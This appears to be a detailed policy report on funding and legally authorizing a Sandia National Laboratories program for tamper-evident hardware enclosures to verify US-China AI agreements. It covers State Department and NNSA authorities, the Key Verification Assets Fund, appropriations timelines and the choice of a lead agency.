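The State Department's diplomats are best placed to write those hypothetical agreements. By law, the department leads American arms control negotiations and tells Congress how well the United States could verify an agreement, so a request from it would show Sandia that the government might one day use the enclosure. The department also has a small fund for verification technology and has invited research on verifying limits on AI. But the most visible American official in the AI talks with China has been the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House has not announced a decision to seek an agreement that would need verification.

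### What the law tells the Secretary to do

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 set up an independent arms control agency. Congress later abolished the agency and transferred its work to the Secretary of State in April 1999. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the Secretary now manages American participation in arms control negotiations, supports research for arms control policy and prepares for any inspection system an agreement might create.

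The Secretary of State can start before there is a treaty, because the U.S. Code allows planning for inspection systems that "may become part" of American arms control, including how to pay for them. The research provisions in the Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (2010) direct the Secretary to arrange studies with public or private institutions and to use existing facilities as far as feasible. An AI verification program at Sandia would fit that instruction better than a new federal laboratory would.

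Research the department sponsors under the act should normally be open to the public, but the Secretary can make exceptions in the public interest. This rule would suit a project that published the enclosure's design and withheld only the attack results.

The department would need those attack results for its reports to Congress. After the United States concludes an arms control agreement, the Secretary must report on how far the country can verify each part of it. For that report, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to assume that the other side could use any method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. If an agreement relied on enclosures, the department would have to consider the possibility that a host would get in through the coolant lines or learn to copy the coating. It could hardly assess those methods honestly without evidence from people who had tried them.

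Congress can also require a report on verifiability much earlier, when either country presents an arms control proposal to the other. The chair or the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee can make the request, so a single skeptic in one of those posts could demand a report before talks had gone far.

### The bureau after the 2025 reorganization

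The office responsible for this work has changed its name twice since April 2023. It was the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance when the State Department (2023) invited proposals for verification research that month. By 2024 it was the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. The 2025 reorganization merged it with the department's nonproliferation bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

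In July 2025 the department also dismissed more than 1,300 people, though it is unclear how many worked on verification. Congress can find out how many specialists remain, because the Secretary must report on request how many professionals each agency assigns full time to arms control verification.

The U.S. Code still requires one assistant secretary to oversee verification and compliance. That official is entitled to join any interagency group whose policies bear directly on verification, unless the Secretary or the under secretary for arms control already sits on it. The president can waive this right on national security grounds.

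Several bureaus share responsibility for AI. The May 2025 reorganization plan gave the under secretary for arms control a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include AI, and moved the bureau for cyberspace and digital policy to the department's economic side. An AI treaty could involve both bureaus and the arms control bureau, whose staff understand inspections but may need help understanding how companies train models.

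The merged bureau does pay for some work on AI. *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026), a June 2026 call for proposals from its Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, sought safeguards against misuse of AI models that work with molecules. DOE laboratories could apply, according to the State Department's *DFOP0018449 FAQ* (2026). The bureau is thus willing to pay a DOE laboratory to work on the danger that AI might help someone build a weapon, as NNSA does with its classifier, but verifying a limit on AI itself would be a different kind of project.

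### The Key Verification Assets Fund

Congress created the Key Verification Assets Fund, usually called the V Fund, in 1999. *Public Law 106–113* lets the Secretary of State transfer money from the fund to DOE, the Defense Department or an intelligence agency to keep, research, develop or acquire technology for verifying arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament "agreements or commitments". The department may use the money only for these purposes, which cover every stage of work on the enclosure, from a survey of seals to the purchase of finished boxes.

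Money is the weak point. The law authorized $5 million a year for fiscal 2000 and 2001, or more than $9 million a year in 2026 prices. The department does not seem to publish later yearly totals. The National Academies estimated that the whole arms control bureau had $11 million for such research in fiscal 2020, which gives a rough ceiling for those totals. The enclosure team would need more than a third of that $11 million every year.

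Individual awards are much smaller. According to the State Department's *Key Verification Assets Fund Program* (2024), projects in 2021–2023 cost $213,000 on average, and the first year usually cost between $50,000 and $150,000. An average award would pay the eight-person team for less than three weeks. The full three-year project, at $12.12 million for a federal customer, would cost about as much as 57 average awards. The department also warned bidders that money for later years might lapse.

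The fund covers many subjects. Its 2021 topics, which the seismology consortium IRIS circulated in *BAA-2021-001 (for DOS/AVC V Fund solicitation) has been posted*, included limits on warhead stockpiles, chemical forensics and the rescue of old seismic records. An undated State Department list, issued under the bureau's older name, ranged from volcanoes in northeast Asia to quantum technology. Its two AI topics were the use of AI as a verification tool and the feasibility of technical mechanisms for verifying AI and autonomous systems. State had therefore asked a version of the enclosure question before the current talks with China began.

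National laboratories may compete for V Fund money. The department does not appear to publish a list of winners, so it is hard to tell how much Sandia has received or whether anyone received money for the AI topic.

A small award could still be useful. $213,000 would pay one Sandia engineer for about five months, enough time to work out with diplomats how long the enclosure must stay sealed, how many repairs to expect and what signs of tampering would convince a government. The 2024 call invited experimental work that would produce a roadmap for a larger program, and it raised the possibility of contributions from other agencies.

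### Whether an AI agreement counts as arms control

The V Fund can support work that isn't tied to a treaty in force. Its statute covers commitments as well as agreements, so a promise between two presidents could qualify. In its 2024 call, the department asked for solutions to problems with current and future agreements.

But a limit on AI might not count as arms control. The 1999 law does not define the term, so a lawyer would probably borrow the definition in the 1961 act, which covers the limitation and verification of "armaments of all kinds" under international agreement. AI that selects targets is easy to describe as an armament, but many large training runs produce commercial models that write software and answer medical questions, which are not easy to describe that way.

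Supporters could reply that arms control already covers civilian industry. IAEA inspectors visit power reactors, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants, because the same facilities could help make weapons. The comparison is reasonable, but those inspections are meant to stop the spread or production of a recognized weapon, while an agreement on training runs might be meant to prevent accidents or a loss of human control. The case for using the V Fund would be stronger if the agreement's text named a military danger, such as cyberattacks by AI.

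The department's general research power is wider, covering the danger of war by accident or miscalculation, the technological factors that help prevent war, and "related problems" that the Secretary thinks need study. A lawyer who doubted that the V Fund applied could rely on that power instead, though it comes with no money.

Calling AI an armament to justify spending from the V Fund would also make it harder for an administration to argue later that the president could limit AI without the Senate or Congress. The 1961 act bars any action that would oblige the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or a new law.

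These doubts seem manageable for a small study. The department has already included AI verification among the fund's topics, so someone there presumably concluded that the statute allowed it. A $12 million program would draw closer scrutiny of whether the statute permits it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Reuters reported in July 2026 that the United States and China were planning a dialogue on AI. Asia Times (2026) predicted that the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

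The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for officials to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a separate communication channel for incidents. The White House promised that the dialogue would next meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

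Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The commitment he described is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi announced in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

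There is no public sign that the two governments discussed verification on either occasion. They had little need to, since neither a hotline nor an exchange of views requires it.

The November commitment concerns weapons, so it fits the V Fund's statute better than a limit on commercial training runs would. But the enclosure, a sealed box around some accelerators, could not show whether an officer had approved a missile launch, and neither country is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its command posts.

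Bessent also concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the September summit. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Secretary of State has "primary responsibility" for arms control negotiations, but only under the president's direction, and Trump seems to treat AI as a matter of economic rivalry and intelligence. State could write a good requirement for the enclosure that the people talking to China had no use for. If Clayton's group took up verification, the assistant secretary for verification would at least have a legal claim to attend.

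Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The argument over binding limits

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue with China but wrote after the September summit that talks must not drift toward global governance. He rejected "a globalist scheme of control", and Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Bessent gives a more practical reason. He thinks American companies need to keep their lead because that lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

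Kratsios objects mainly to international institutions, which does not rule out every kind of verification. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces without a global body in charge, and two countries could use the enclosure the same way. Winning political support for Chinese inspectors in American data centers would still be hard.

Bessent's argument is harder to answer. If a lead in AI protects the United States, an agreement that slows both countries trades some of that protection for a promise. That makes sense only if American officials doubt the lead will last or fear something a lead cannot prevent.

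People who want binding limits do fear such a thing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on November 30 that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control. An American lead would not help much if the American system escaped control. Supporters of limits also argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone. If each side could check the other, both could slow down without having to trust each other.

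Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The checks could create demand for verification equipment, though it is unclear who would carry them out or whether they would cover the chips in a data center. Washington, however, has asked the G20 to leave AI alone. Britain could also pay for some of the research, subject to DOE's extra reviews for foreign sponsors.

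### From a White House decision to a laboratory

A full enclosure program would normally go through five steps. The last column gives the public position in early December 2026.

| Step | Who acts | What they produce | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that the United States may seek a verifiable AI agreement | The president, with National Security Council staff | An instruction to agencies | No public decision |
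| Agree on a requirement | State, DOE, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and probably the Treasury | A statement of what the equipment must do | None published, though State has invited studies |
| Request the work | State's arms control bureau | A statement of work and a budget | No known request for an enclosure |
| Commit the money | State and DOE | A signed interagency agreement | Not started |
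| Accept the work | DOE's contracting officer and Sandia's operator | A contract modification and a charge code | Not started |

The presidential decision could be a paragraph telling agencies to prepare ways of checking limits on AI, without committing the United States to sign anything. Project Vela began with little more than that. The instruction should specify who is in charge, since State has the legal authority but Bessent has the contacts.

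State has experience with the second step. In 2004 its verification bureau co-chaired an interagency group on arms control technology and chaired another on treaty monitoring, according to an archived State Department page. In 2013 the bureau issued a list of research priorities. *Verification Technology Research and Development Needs* stated that some items would take years of basic research and that deployment would require diplomatic groundwork. A similar list for AI would give an NNSA program manager or a Sandia engineer an official document to cite.

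Agencies could improve the requirement by rehearsing an inspection. Congress ordered similar rehearsals in the law that created the V Fund, which required the president to run trial visits at government laboratories and private companies while diplomats were still negotiating inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The trials were meant to show whether inspectors could do their job without exposing military or commercial secrets. The United States rejected the proposed inspection system in 2001. A similar trial in an American data center could still show how often technicians need to open a rack and what the operator would refuse to let inspectors see.

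State would then have to choose how to send the money. The V Fund's statute refers to transfers, and using one could disqualify the project from section 4816's exception for outside customers. In its 2024 call, the department instead planned to use interagency acquisition agreements with federal laboratories. Such an agreement could keep State as the customer of an ordinary Strategic Partnership Project. At its usual size, the V Fund could not pay for the whole program, so State would also need a larger budget or a partner such as the Pentagon.

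The department can begin without any of this, because it already has the authority to commission research, and a study the size of an average V Fund award does not need a presidential decision. In 2024, short papers were due by April 18, and bidders invited to continue had two weeks to write a full proposal. The bureau could include AI hardware in its next call, on a similar schedule. The call should pose a general question so that DOE would let its laboratories respond.

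## What Congress would have to do

The State Department could order a small study of AI treaty verification on its own authority, but its usual awards are far too small to pay for a $12 million enclosure. Members of Congress who wanted the full project could request a study, urge NNSA to spend money it already has, authorize a program, create a budget line or amend section 4816. If NNSA were to pay, no single step would be enough, because some give permission without money and others provide money that NNSA's lawyers might still refuse to spend.

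### From a study to a change in the law

A study is the easiest thing for Congress to get. A committee can request one from the Government Accountability Office by letter, or Congress can order NNSA to write one. Such an order requires NNSA to deliver a document but doesn't ensure that it will be good. After Congress asked for a nonproliferation research plan in the fiscal 2015 defense act, NNSA first sent two pages and did not produce a detailed plan until 2018.

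Congress could give NNSA 90 days to state in writing whether section 4816 prevents it from paying for tamper-evident hardware for AI servers. This would be more useful than asking for another broad plan. If NNSA said yes, members would know what to amend. If it said no, a program manager would have the written support that cautious officials want. In either case, Sandia staff would still need a funded account to charge their work to.

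Congress could go a step further with report language. Appropriations committees explain their bills in reports, and negotiators explain the final version in a joint statement. In either document, they could direct NNSA to spend $4 million of its Proliferation Detection money on the enclosure. NNSA would probably comply, because the same committees decide its next budget, but the instruction would not be law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children that Congress had discussed in its reports but never required by statute. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review how the agency had divided its lump-sum appropriation.

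Report language also cannot override a statute. If NNSA's lawyers thought section 4816 barred the enclosure, the agency would have to refuse the money, no matter how firmly a committee worded its request.

An authorization could solve that problem. If Congress used the defense act to direct NNSA to develop equipment for verifying AI agreements as part of its nonproliferation program, NNSA's lawyers could treat its nonproliferation money as available for the work. They could also argue that a newer, more specific law takes priority over section 4816, though it would be safer for Congress to state this outright. The act should use "shall", since "may" would leave the choice to NNSA.

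But authorizing a program does not fund it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Appropriators could have ignored either figure. CAISI already receives money without a statute of its own, so for an agency with clear legal authority, the appropriation matters more than a new authorization.

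Congress could fund the work through a named budget line. Energy and water acts normally require DOE to follow the funding table in the joint statement, so a $4 million row for AI verification would bind NNSA, even though a sentence on the same page would not. Putting the amount in the act itself would make the requirement stronger. Either way, Congress would have to renew the line every year, and the line might not settle the dispute over section 4816, because courts and agency lawyers are reluctant to conclude that an appropriation has changed another law without saying so.

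New Mexico's members could not add the line as an earmark for Sandia. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that both chambers limited fiscal 2027 earmarks in this bill to certain water projects. Supporters would instead need to persuade the subcommittee to fund the work as a national program.

Amending section 4816 would be the most lasting step. Congress could add AI treaty verification to the permitted uses of NNSA's AI money, which would help NNSA pay for the work itself. Or it could extend the exception for outside customers to other parts of DOE, which would help the Office of Science pay Sandia. Either change would remove a legal obstacle, but a manager with no requirement for the enclosure and no spare money would still be unlikely to fund it.

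### What a sufficient provision would contain

A provision for the enclosure could fit on a page. In plain words, it would need to cover the following:

- The purpose is to develop and test equipment for verifying international limits on AI computing, starting with tamper-evident enclosures. NNSA may do this work despite section 4816.
- The Secretary of State decides what the equipment must do, and NNSA manages the laboratory work. One named official in each agency is responsible.
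- NNSA receives $6 million a year for three years, and the money does not expire. The eight-person team would use $4 million a year, which leaves $2 million for servers, prototypes and an outside red team.
- The agencies may share the open design with foreign governments and hold joint tests abroad, including with countries whose citizens cannot normally enter NNSA's laboratories. Classification and export rules still apply.
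- NNSA reports every year on costs, progress and whether the enclosure survived attack. The public gets an unclassified report, and the relevant committees also get the attack results.

The $6 million is illustrative, but Congress should fund more than salaries. Otherwise, the engineers might have no accelerators to test their design on.

The provision should also state that the research does not commit the United States to any agreement. Kratsios and others in the administration oppose global controls on AI, and some members would support preparing for an inspection only if they remained free to vote against the agreement. It would also help to require the State Department to report after two years on whether any likely agreement would use the enclosure, so that Congress could decide whether to continue before NNSA paid for the last round of prototypes.

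These clauses belong to different committees. The armed services committees would normally write NNSA's authority, the foreign policy committees would write State's, and appropriators would provide the money. House rules generally discourage putting permanent policy in a spending bill, although the House can waive them. Leaders often combine unrelated measures in a large year-end bill, which may be the best chance of passing all the clauses together.

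Congress could write a shorter provision if it gave the money to the State Department. State could then hire Sandia as an outside customer under section 4816's existing exception, and nobody would have to justify spending a nuclear appropriation on AI. The department's V Fund is already meant for verification technology, though $6 million exceeds the $5 million a year that Congress first authorized for the whole fund. The act would still need to list AI verification as a permitted use, because a limit on commercial training runs might not count as arms control.

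Any such item would go in a different spending bill, the one that funds the State Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its fiscal 2027 version on November 16. Its chair, Susan Collins, said the bill would give the department more resources for new security challenges, a theme that supporters of verification could at least use.

### When money could reach Sandia

The energy and water bill for fiscal 2027 shows how slowly a new budget line could move. President Trump sent Congress his request on April 3, 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 34–25 on May 20 (ExchangeMonitor, *House Appropriations passes energy and water bill*, 2026), and the House planned a floor debate for late June (Picon, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its version until November 12,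 six weeks after the fiscal year began.

The government is running on a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level. The House gave it final approval on September 1, and it lasts through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Lawmakers expect another one, probably until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House has reportedly suggested March 31.

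A continuing resolution normally bars agencies from starting activities that were not funded the year before. Under one, NNSA could keep developing seals for nuclear treaties, but it could not use the resolution's money to start an AI verification program. It might be able to add a small task to an existing project on tamper detection. It could probably also use nonproliferation money left over from earlier years, since that money does not expire and did not come from the resolution.

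The House committee's bill would cut NNSA's nonproliferation account by $282 million, or 12 percent. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear lawmakers protest nonproliferation cuts during bill markup* describes objections from senior Democrats. Until Congress passes a final bill, temporary funding lets NNSA operate at about the higher fiscal 2026 rate. But a manager who might face the cut in March has good reason to save money for existing projects.

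Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a continuing resolution. The White House has already asked for several, including money for missile defense and wildfire fighting. An exception for the enclosure would be legal, but such a small project would need an unusually determined sponsor to get one.

Suppose the president decided in January 2027 that the United States should prepare to verify an AI agreement. The table assumes that once a new law provides the money, it would take two months for the White House budget office to release it, DOE to issue a work authorization, and Sandia to open a charge code.

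| Source of money | When the law takes effect | When Sandia could start |
|---|---|---|
| Existing State or NNSA money | No new law | Spring 2027, if the agency's lawyers agree |
| Final fiscal 2027 act | End of March 2027 | End of May 2027 |
| Fiscal 2028 act, on time | October 1, 2027 | Early December 2027 |
| Fiscal 2028 act, as late as the fiscal 2026 one | Late January 2028 | Late March 2028 |
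| Fiscal 2028 act, six months late | End of March 2028 | End of May 2028 |

The fourth row is the most realistic for a new budget line. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 energy and water act on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). With the same delay, Sandia would receive the first money about 14 months after the president's decision.

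Adding the enclosure to the final fiscal 2027 act would be much faster but harder, because negotiators mainly settle differences between texts that the two chambers have already written, and this item would be new to them. Congress could also extend the continuing resolution to the end of September instead of passing a full act, as it did for fiscal 2025. The new Congress that meets in January will have to reintroduce any bill the old one has not passed, although negotiators can reuse the text.

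If Congress gave AI verification even $500,000 in the final 2027 act, the activity would probably no longer count as new when fiscal 2028 began. Sandia could then keep a couple of people working on it through another continuing resolution while Congress debated the larger amount.

The president's fiscal 2028 request is a more predictable opportunity. Agencies usually prepare their requests many months ahead, so January would be late to add the budget line. But Trump sent the last budget in April, two months after the legal deadline, and a similar delay would give DOE time to revise its draft. Members could also ask for the line when the subcommittees collect requests in the spring.

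The defense authorization act has a separate calendar and usually passes in December, so a decision in January would come just too late for the fiscal 2027 act. An amendment to section 4816 would probably have to wait until December 2027. If the appropriation was also late, NNSA could get money for the enclosure and clear authority to spend it within weeks of each other. If the appropriation passed on time in October, the money might come two months before the authority.

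Project Vela avoided this kind of wait because the Pentagon paid for its first year with emergency funds and money from other programs. NNSA or State could start the enclosure similarly only if it already had money that fit the purpose.

### Why the Genesis Mission could start sooner

Congress had already funded work that fit the Genesis Mission's purpose before Trump launched it. In the July 2025 tax and spending law, Congress gave DOE $150 million to prepare the laboratories' scientific data for AI and to begin developing AI models for science. Trump launched Genesis four months later with an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, directed DOE to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and data in a platform that could train scientific AI models and run robotic laboratories.

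The order and the appropriation had similar purposes, so DOE did not have to wait for a new law. According to the University of Washington, DOE had announced 26 science and technology challenges by February 12, 2026, and it launched a consortium to help arrange partnerships. But Genesis awards took time, and Fermilab's contract had no terms for them until July, eight months after the order.

The enclosure would cost only 8 percent of that $150 million, but DOE could not simply have added it to Genesis, because the money was for scientific data and models and the enclosure would help inspectors check how someone else used AI. Even if a president signed an equally ambitious order on treaty verification, agencies would still need an appropriation that covered the work.

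Genesis has had more trouble getting its own office. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion in unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to run Genesis. It also proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* put the total for DOE's science programs, apparently including the new office, at $8.38 billion, slightly more than in fiscal 2026.

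The Congressional Research Service notes that House appropriators left out the transfer for the new office. They instead proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science and included more support for AI and Genesis, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary. They were willing to pay for the president's program but preferred to do so through an existing office. Supporters of the enclosure should probably ask for a budget line in an existing program, since appropriators could also object to a new AI verification office.

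### Proposals and bills so far

The most direct proposal for this work comes from a paper rather than a bill. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has taken control of the most advanced AI development. It proposes a verification project at a DOE laboratory so that the government could still choose an international slowdown if the technology looked too dangerous. The laboratory would adapt existing methods, such as satellite monitoring and measuring a data center's energy use, and develop new ones.

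Hastings-Woodhouse wanted devices that monitor computations as they happen and ideally prevent forbidden ones. This is more ambitious than the enclosure project, because a tamper-evident enclosure only shows inspectors that someone has interfered. She cited an estimate that convincing prototypes of one of these monitoring devices would take about 18 months of concerted work. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritize this work. She also suggested cooperating with Britain's Safeguarded AI program.

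That paper covers treaty verification, but it does not identify an appropriation or discuss section 4816, which Congress had not yet passed when the paper came out. The verification project would not require the government to take over AI development, and Congress could fund it now without adopting the rest of the plan.

Two bills give DOE or NNSA a role in testing AI, but neither seems to cover treaty verification. The July 2026 House bill for an NNSA AI nuclear evaluation program, which ExchangeMonitor reported, would not obviously let NNSA develop equipment to check how much computing another country uses.

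Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a DOE program to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Developers that deployed a system without taking part could face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would be far more forceful than CAISI's voluntary testing, but it would apply only to developers subject to American law. The bill would not give inspectors access to a Chinese data center or pay for the equipment they would need there.

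Testing could still help negotiators decide what to limit. If DOE found that a certain kind of training reliably produced dangerous abilities, an agreement could focus on that training. Engineers would then have to find out whether monitors could recognize it.

Both bills will expire in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, which would be a good time to add a paragraph on verification equipment. The House bill is easier to adapt because it already gives the work to NNSA. Adding the enclosure to the Senate bill would make it part of a much larger dispute over regulating AI companies.

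### Which agency should lead

Congress would have to choose an agency to manage the research. NNSA has the most relevant experience, but several other agencies would avoid some of its legal problems.

| Possible lead | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Experience with seals, inspections and attack tests | Section 4816, a nuclear budget and a ban on most Chinese visitors |
| DOE's Office of Science | Budget outside NNSA, and more open laboratories such as Oak Ridge | Its purpose is basic research |
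| CAISI | Knowledge of commercial AI models and companies | Small budget and no laboratory for building enclosures |
| Defense Department FFRDCs | Secure facilities, technical staff and existing contracts | They need a Pentagon sponsor, and a rival may distrust them |
| A new Commerce Department FFRDC | Competitive pay and close contact with industry | Slow and expensive to set up |

House appropriators want to increase the Office of Science's budget while cutting NNSA's nonproliferation account, which makes the office look like an attractive sponsor for verification work. It could study how to recognize a large training run from outside measurements. But its money is for basic research, so Congress would need to explicitly assign it the development of a finished inspection device.

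CAISI could help write the requirement. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already publishes a standard for secure cryptographic hardware that includes tests for signs of tampering. But four million dollars would be 40 percent of what CAISI could receive in fiscal 2026, and it would have to hire another organization to build and attack the enclosure. CAISI could more easily lead work on software that classifies training runs than work on hardware.

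The Defense Department's research centers could start sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to check the government's evaluations of AI models. These centers already have contracts and secure facilities, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. The proposal concerns the cyber abilities of American models, so it does not include treaty verification.

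The federation's main criticism of the current system does apply to the enclosure, though. Under a June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need special handling and decides which ones meet it. The federation worries that nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. The project would have the same weakness if Sandia designed the enclosure and was the only laboratory to attack it. Congress could require a second laboratory to repeat the attack tests, and a Pentagon center would be a good choice.

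Another Federation of American Scientists paper, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new FFRDC to evaluate AI models, develop standards and advise on export controls. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full-size version, the paper cites a Pentagon-sponsored center with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million.

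The federation does not propose treaty verification as one of the new center's jobs. Congress could add it, but that would not speed up the enclosure. The Commerce Department published its first notice about a cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. At that pace, a center announced in January 2027 would have an operator in about June 2028. Sandia could have started work by then even if Congress passed the fiscal 2028 appropriation six months late.

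The Commerce center would also have to prove that existing organizations could not meet the need. That case is plausible for testing commercial AI models but hard to make for seals, which Sandia has worked on for decades. Because the center would help decide which AI hardware to keep from China, its staff might be uncomfortable demonstrating hardware to Chinese engineers. A new FFRDC makes more sense if Congress wants a permanent program covering software, chips and model evaluations as well as enclosures.

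### Whether to avoid DOE laboratories altogether

Congress could instead give the money to universities or companies. A university or small company that charged $300,000 per person-year would do the same work for $7.2 million instead of $12 million. Its engineers might also start sooner because they would not need DOE work authorizations or months of classification review. The Federation of American Scientists notes that closer DOE oversight of its research centers has led to complaints of micromanagement.

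Secrecy is a more serious objection, because Chinese engineers could visit a university much more easily than Sandia and might trust the university's results more. DOE laboratories also know little about commercial AI data centers. The federation notes that Los Alamos and Berkeley have large AI programs, but these mainly use AI for scientific discovery.

Hiring people who understand AI chips might use up some of the savings. New PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for most government employees, according to the federation, and senior researchers can earn five times as much or more. Sandia could get some of this knowledge through a cooperative agreement, and Congress could separately pay for a company to lend engineers.

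The attack tests are much harder to move. A university may be very good at finding flaws in hardware, but it will not usually know how foreign intelligence services have defeated seals. If its researchers got clearances and began using that information, they would need secure rooms and reviews before publishing. The university would then face many of the restrictions Congress was trying to avoid.

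The objections are therefore convincing for much of the design work but not for the whole project. Congress could let the lead agency give the $9 million of design and cooling work to a university or company and reserve the other $3 million for attack tests at Sandia. The university or company would publish its drawings and build the prototypes, and Sandia would privately tell it which parts to change. The lead agency would have to divide the work before asking for bids, because Sandia is an FFRDC and cannot compete with private firms for the design contract.
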